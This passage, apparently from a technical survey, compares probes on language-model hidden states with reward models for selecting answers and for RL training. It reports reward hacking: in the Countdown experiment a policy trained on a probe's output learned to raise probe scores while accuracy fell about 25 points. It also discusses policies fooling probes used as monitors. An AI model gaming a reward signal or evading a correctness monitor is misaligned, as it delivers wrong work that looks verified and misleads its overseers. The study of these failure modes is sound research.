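Most selection experiments probe the model that generated the answers, with its weights frozen. This takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the hidden states, whereas a reward model has to process every answer from the beginning.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, began with a preliminary test on MATH, a set of competition problems. They averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over all the tokens of each solution and fitted a linear classifier at every layer. In cross-validation, the classifiers predicted whether a solution was correct with about 80% accuracy. The model solved 47% of MATH problems in a later experiment, so labelling every solution incorrect would probably have scored a little over 50%. But the classifiers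 may have partly been detecting hard problems. The test pooled solutions to different problems, so a problem's difficulty would help predict whether its solution was correct. Accuracy was also about the same at every layer, and detecting a hard problem should take less computation than checking a solution.

Their selection method, SWIFT, reads every token. A linear layer takes the hidden states from all layers at token $t$ and outputs a value $r_t$ and a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The answer's rating is the weighted average

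$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

For each dataset, Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on 6,000 questions with eight labelled answers each. They compared it with six open reward models, one of which they also fine-tuned on the same kind of data. The table gives best-of-N accuracy in per cent, averaged over three generators and over N = 4, 16 and 64:

| Dataset | Best of six reward models | Fine-tuned reward model | SWIFT |
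|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

SWIFT has at most 300,000 parameters, while the reward models have about 7 to 13 billion, but SWIFT had the advantage of learning from correctness labels for each dataset and each generator. Fine-tuning Eurus-7B on such labels raised its average from 46.5% to 67.9% on AQuA-RAT and from 84.8% to 88.4% on GSM8K, which closed most of the gap to SWIFT. On MATH, fine-tuning had almost no effect, and SWIFT stayed 6.4 points ahead.

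One of the six reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was trained from the Llama model that wrote a third of the answers. For those answers, we can compare SWIFT on the original network with the score of a reward model built from it. At N = 16, SWIFT reached 59.4% on MATH and 84.0% on code comprehension, while Skywork reached 52.4% and 70.8%. On GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, the two were within 0.2 points. The original network therefore contains information about some kinds of correctness that would improve the reward model's choices. Guo and colleagues didn't probe the Skywork model, so we don't know whether reward training preserves this information.

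A version of SWIFT trained on logits, the numbers the generator assigns to every possible next token, averaged 52.8% on MATH. That is close to the best reward model and 4.7 points below the version trained on hidden states. The hidden states seem to contain useful information that the logits either lack or encode in a form that is harder for a linear method to read.

#### A verifier trained on answers to the same question

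*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trains a verifier with about 2 million parameters on the generator's last-layer hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to every pair of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which removes question difficulty from the training signal.

In best-of-8 selection with four Qwen3 models on four mathematics datasets, HSRM matched or beat a text-only verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that also reads only text, did about as well as HSRM on GSM8K and better on the harder datasets.

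Li and Zhu then varied what a small verifier reads. These results are for GSM8K answers by Qwen3-1.7B:

| Input | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | AUROC within questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answer | 82.2 | 0.519 |
| Last hidden state | 86.1 | 0.691 |
| Hidden state after each step | 86.3 | 0.714 |
| Hidden states after each step, top four layers | 86.9 | 0.724 |
| Text and hidden states, top four layers | 86.2 | 0.707 |

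The first row doesn't show that the text lacks the information, because the text verifier had to learn to read from a few hundred questions, while the hidden states come from a network that had already learned language and arithmetic. The 7-billion-parameter process reward model uses a pretrained network to read the same kind of text and does at least as well. The second row is more relevant to reward models because it shows that most of the improvement is available from the last hidden state, which is the input to a reward head, although this verifier, unlike a typical reward head, is not linear.

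The position of the hidden states matters more when a model deliberates at length before answering. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, reading only the hidden states after the deliberation raised within-question AUROC from 0.672 to 0.884. Li and Zhu suggest that earlier hidden states may reflect a wrong idea that the model later corrects. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed, at 86.3% and 87.0%.

HSRM's lead over much simpler methods is small. For each of the 16 combinations, Li and Zhu compared it with the best of several fixed rules, such as choosing the shortest answer or the one with the highest total probability. HSRM beat the best rule in 12 combinations, but never by more than 2.4 points. This comparison favours the rules, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to use. The verifier sometimes ranked answers to the same question only slightly better than chance. For example, its within-question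 AUROC was 0.54 with the 14B generator on MATH-500.

#### Distance from past successes

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) rank solutions without a trained classifier in *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, published at the ACL conference. For each solution, they subtract the hidden states at the start of the written reasoning from those at the end, layer by layer. They separately average the differences for 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. A new solution ranks higher the closer its difference is to the average for correct solutions.

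An earlier version of the paper, *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the full results. Each generator wrote 64 solutions per problem. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Generator and test | Majority vote of all 64 | Top-ranked solution | Majority vote of top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
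| Polaris 4B, AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Nemotron 1.5B, GPQA | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| Polaris 4B, GPQA | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek 8B, GPQA | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 |

The competition has only 30 problems a year, so the largest gain, from 56.7% to 70.0%, is four problems. On GPQA, the top-ranked solution was less accurate than a majority vote for two of the three generators. For Polaris, it was also less accurate than a solution picked at random, which would be right 55.2% of the time. The averages came from mathematics, so GPQA tests transfer, and the signal transfers poorly when used alone to pick one answer.

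Liang and colleagues also used one model's hidden states to rank another model's solutions, which is closer to how a reward model works. Ranking DeepSeek-7B's solutions with Nemotron's hidden states gave 80.0% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 76.7% for majority vote. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes a model a better verifier because the model trains on failures as well as successes. The explanation is plausible, but a difference of one problem is little evidence for it.

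### Scores that rank texts backwards

The benchmark *JudgeBreak* (2026) tests the second source of signals on text that the probed model did not write. Its 95 settings include creative writing, summaries, safety and ten languages, and most of its labels concern quality rather than correctness. Linear probes on Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model, picked the better text in 78.1% of pairs on average. The best alternative, whether a reward model or GPT-5.4 as a judge, averaged 70.1%.

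The probes ranked first in only 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average depends on large leads in some settings. Choosing the layer by cross-validation improved accuracy by 8 points on average, as large as the probes' overall lead. When annotators disagreed about quality, every method performed near chance.

The largest difference was on creative writing rated by experts. The probes were 96% accurate, while reward models were 11% to 15% accurate across 14 aspects of quality. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward models usually preferred the text that experts rated lower. Reversing every choice would raise their accuracy to between 85% and 89%, and only the remaining 7 to 11 points needed to match the probes would require better information than the scores provide. The similar results on all 14 aspects suggest that the better and worse texts differ in some general way, perhaps in a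 style that reward models favour and experts dislike. Developers couldn't reverse a reward model's scores everywhere, though, because the same scores rank many other texts correctly.

None of these selection experiments shows a probe on a reward model beating that model's own score. In those that include a reward model, the probe is applied to a different network and was usually trained on labels closer to the test than the reward model's.

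### Why training puts more pressure on a probe than selection does

Best-of-N can only return an answer that the model has sampled, so it can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, however highly the probe ranks it. With best-of-16, an error that the model makes once in a million attempts has at most a 16-in-a-million chance of being returned.

The overall change is usually expressed as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the returned answers have become. Suppose there are no ties, and let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that rank below a given one. For a single random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its density is $N u^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

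$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

When a probe selects the best of N sampled answers, the KL divergence of the selected answers' distribution from the original policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, because ties in the probe's scores can only lower it. This bound is about 1.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64, regardless of what the probe measures.

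Reinforcement learning repeats the search. It makes highly rated answers more likely, samples again from the changed policy, and continues from there, so an answer that was rare at the start can become the usual one. The penalty on drifting from the starting model limits this only as far as its strength $\beta$ allows. If $r$ is the probe's output, the policy that does best under the penalty satisfies

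$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, if the probe rates one answer a point higher than another, training can multiply their relative likelihood by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, in favor of the higher-rated answer. A high AUROC on ordinary answers then offers little protection, because it measures how well the probe ranks answers in the test set, and training moves the policy away from those answers. A policy trained on a probe's output can learn to get high probe scores without giving correct answers.

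### Training with a reward model's hidden states as a filter

A cautious way to use hidden states in training is to keep the score as the reward and use the hidden states only to choose which samples to train on. Huo and colleagues tried this with a reward model they had trained on 400,000 preference pairs. They used the labelled data from MRMBench to find the centres of clusters in the reward model's hidden states. During PPO, they discarded every answer whose hidden state was more than a set distance from all the centres, assuming that the score is less reliable for unfamiliar answers.

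The resulting chatbot beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 57.3% for standard PPO and 54.3% when the same number of answers was discarded at random. The gain therefore didn't come just from training on fewer answers. However, these test results come from one training run per method, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

The filter also doesn't check correctness. It would accept a polished wrong answer of a familiar kind and discard a correct answer written in an unusual way. Its success suggests that a reward model's hidden states can indicate when to distrust the score, which is different from using them to replace the score.

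### Training on probes of the policy itself

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, used the same probe for selecting answers and for training. The task was Countdown, in which a model combines three or four numbers into an equation that equals a target, and a program can check every answer. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for 100 steps with the program's check as the reward, then fitted a linear probe to its hidden state at the end of the reasoning. On new problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.98.

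Selecting the answer the probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. The model was right 98% of the time when it answered only the half of the problems where the probe's confidence was highest. The model also tended to write several answers in one response, and using the probe to choose among them raised accuracy from 57.4% to 66.1%. Choosing a correct answer whenever the response contained one would have given 67.1%.

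When Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's output as the reward, accuracy fell by 25 points. It fell by 22 points when they started from the model as it was before any reinforcement learning. In the first case, the decline began only around step 40, so a shorter experiment could have looked successful.

Training on the probe may also have changed what its direction does inside the policy. Before this training, adding the direction to the hidden state changed accuracy by between −7 and +2 points compared with adding a random direction. Afterwards, it raised accuracy by 8 points. The first test used 97 partial solutions, and if the second was about as large, chance could account for much of the difference. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a direction keeps its role as the network changes.

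#### The probe as a baseline

The project proposes a safer role for the probe. Many training algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward, a rough forecast of it that makes the updates less noisy. The update for an answer $y$ is then proportional to $(R - b)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)$, where $R$ is the program's verdict and $b$ is the baseline. If $b$ doesn't depend on $y$, its average contribution is

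$$b \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1. To meet the condition, Yeung and Ramaswamy compute each answer's baseline without using that answer, from the others sampled for the same problem. A poor probe would make training noisier, but it couldn't make a wrong answer pay. They present this as a mathematical argument and don't claim that it improves accuracy.

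They also tested two intermediate designs. The first multiplied the probe's output by the program's verdict, which limited a wrong answer to a tenth of the full reward. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than in ordinary training. The second sampled eight responses and trained only on the four that the probe ranked highest, and accuracy was 1.5 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant. The second design still changed how the policy wrote, even though the probe only selected training data. The average number of answers per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91.

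#### A probe corrected for earlier mistakes

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) reports a success with the policy's own internal signals. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solves tasks in several steps by calling software tools. The usual reward arrives only at the end, so the paper aims to reward each step with a probe.

Kim and colleagues first checked how ordinary probes respond when an earlier step contains a mistake. In each case, the next step either continued the mistake fluently or repaired it. Three kinds of probe on the hidden states did no better than chance, and tended to rate steps that continued the mistake above steps that repaired it. They conclude that these probes track whether a step fits what came before, not whether it is correct. Xu and colleagues made a similar claim about the scores of reward models for mathematics, so replacing a score with a probe may not remove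 this weakness.

PAIR adds a second linear classifier. It reads the first probe's output together with statistics on attention, which describe how strongly the model draws on different earlier tokens. Kim and colleagues fit it to histories with and without mistakes. The table gives the policy's success rate in per cent on two sets of tool-use tasks, averaged over three training runs:

| Source of the reward | GTA | ToolBench |
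|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| Probe on the last token | 13.7 | 38.4 |
| Probe on the average over tokens | 18.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge of each step | 23.9 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 24.9 | 45.0 |

The last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.90 for judging single steps on GTA, yet the policy trained on it had the lowest GTA success rate of the policies compared. The ordinary probes were not clearly better than the final outcome as a training signal on either set.

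PAIR's advantage is clearer on ToolBench than on GTA, where the standard deviation between runs was 4 to 6 points. Part of this advantage comes from an added step that compares each rating with the average of earlier ratings. When Kim and colleagues used PAIR's output directly, the policy reached about 23.0% and 41.5%, slightly less than with the GPT-4o-mini judge.

These runs didn't end in a collapse like the one on Countdown. The model was larger, the tasks and training algorithms differed, and the Countdown decline took about 40 steps to appear. We can't tell from the two studies which of these differences mattered, or whether PAIR would remain useful in a much longer run.

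### Comparing the remedies

If a reward model encodes correctness that its score underuses, developers have several options. They differ in how many correctness labels they need and in what the policy ends up optimising:

| Remedy | Where correctness labels are needed | What the policy optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Refit the reward head | Training pairs for the head | The new head |
| Add a probe to the score | Training the probe and setting its weight | The score and the probe together |
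| Use a probe as a filter | Training the probe | The score, on answers that pass |
| Use a probe as an alarm | Training the probe and checking alarms | The score |
| Reward checkable answers | Every answer during training | The check |

#### A new head or an added probe

Refitting the head requires no change to the rest of the system, and the new head is just as fast as the old one. But using it as a reward exposes it to the same optimization pressure as any other probe. The Countdown result doesn't transfer directly, since the reward model stays frozen and the policy can't alter the reward model's hidden states by changing its own weights. The policy could still produce text that the new head scores incorrectly. Developers would probably need to label fresh answers from the policy during training and refit the head to them. A head fitted only to correctness would also lose what the old one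 learned about tone, relevance and safety.

Adding a probe to the score keeps that information. If the probe reads the same last hidden state as the head, with weights $w_p$, and $\lambda$ sets its influence, the sum is

$$r + \lambda\, w_p \cdot h = (w_r + \lambda w_p) \cdot h + b$$

The sum is again a linear head, and once the probe is fixed, only $\lambda$ remains to be chosen. In the two-coordinate example, the head gave 1.6 points to the plain right answer and 2.7 to the polished wrong one. A probe that reads only correctness adds $\lambda$ points to the right answer, so any $\lambda$ above 1.1 corrects the ranking. But if the hidden state records correctness with noise, the probe can end up parallel to the head, and the sum then ranks every answer as the old score did.

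A probe on a different layer or a different model can add more, because its errors may differ from the score's. Guo and colleagues rescaled SWIFT's ratings and the scores of external reward models to the same range and averaged them. They also tried choosing the answer with the best rank from either source. Both combinations tended to improve accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, but not on MATH, where SWIFT alone was already far better than the reward models. These experiments only tested answer selection, so they don't show how well a combined reward would work in training.

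#### Filters and alarms

Developers could use a correctness probe as an alarm without changing the reward. During training, they would track the policy's average score and the share of its answers that the probe accepts. If the score kept rising while that share fell, they would stop and check a sample of answers against a reliable standard. Because the policy isn't rewarded for satisfying the probe, training doesn't directly teach it to fool the probe. The probe could still become inaccurate on new kinds of text, so periodic checks would have to include some answers it accepted.

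A filter puts more pressure on the policy than an alarm does, because the policy learns only from answers that pass. In the Countdown design that kept four out of eight responses, filtering changed the policy's style within one training run. Both filters and alarms are safer when they use the hidden states of a frozen model, which can't shift as the policy's weights change.

When selecting answers, a system can abstain unless the probe is confident, and instead sample more answers, ask a person or decline. This approach gave 98% accuracy on half of the Countdown problems.

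#### Checkable rewards

When a program can check every answer, the result of that check is a better reward than the probe. On Countdown, 100 steps of training with this reward raised accuracy from 28.6% to 53.5% on a test set of only 50 problems. Adding the probe to the reward brought no significant improvement. A program's check can still miss errors, because a correct final answer may come from faulty reasoning and a test suite may not catch every bug.

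Probes need correctness labels too, which limits where they are useful. If every answer has a label, a developer has little reason to train a policy on a probe rather than on the labels. A probe is more useful when people can check a few thousand answers but not the millions that training may produce, or when a probe trained on questions with checkable answers also works on other questions.

The second use depends on transfer, and the evidence for transfer is mixed. Li and Zhu trained HSRM only on grade-school problems and tested it on olympiad problems from OlympiadBench. It beat the text-only verifier with all four generators and came close to the 7-billion-parameter process reward model. But all of these methods often failed to choose a correct answer when the eight candidates included one. Kim and colleagues trained policies on tool-use tasks and tested them on HotpotQA, which requires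 combining facts from several documents. The policy trained with PAIR ranked first among 16 policies. When Liang and colleagues moved from mathematics to science, the top-ranked answer became worse than a majority vote for two of three generators.

Researchers can measure how well a probe transfers from easy questions to difficult ones only where the difficult ones have reference answers. To imitate the case where they don't, researchers could fit a probe on a reward model using easy questions and use the reference answers for difficult ones only in the final evaluation. The wrong answers should include some from a policy trained on that reward model's score, since the probe would have to detect those errors.
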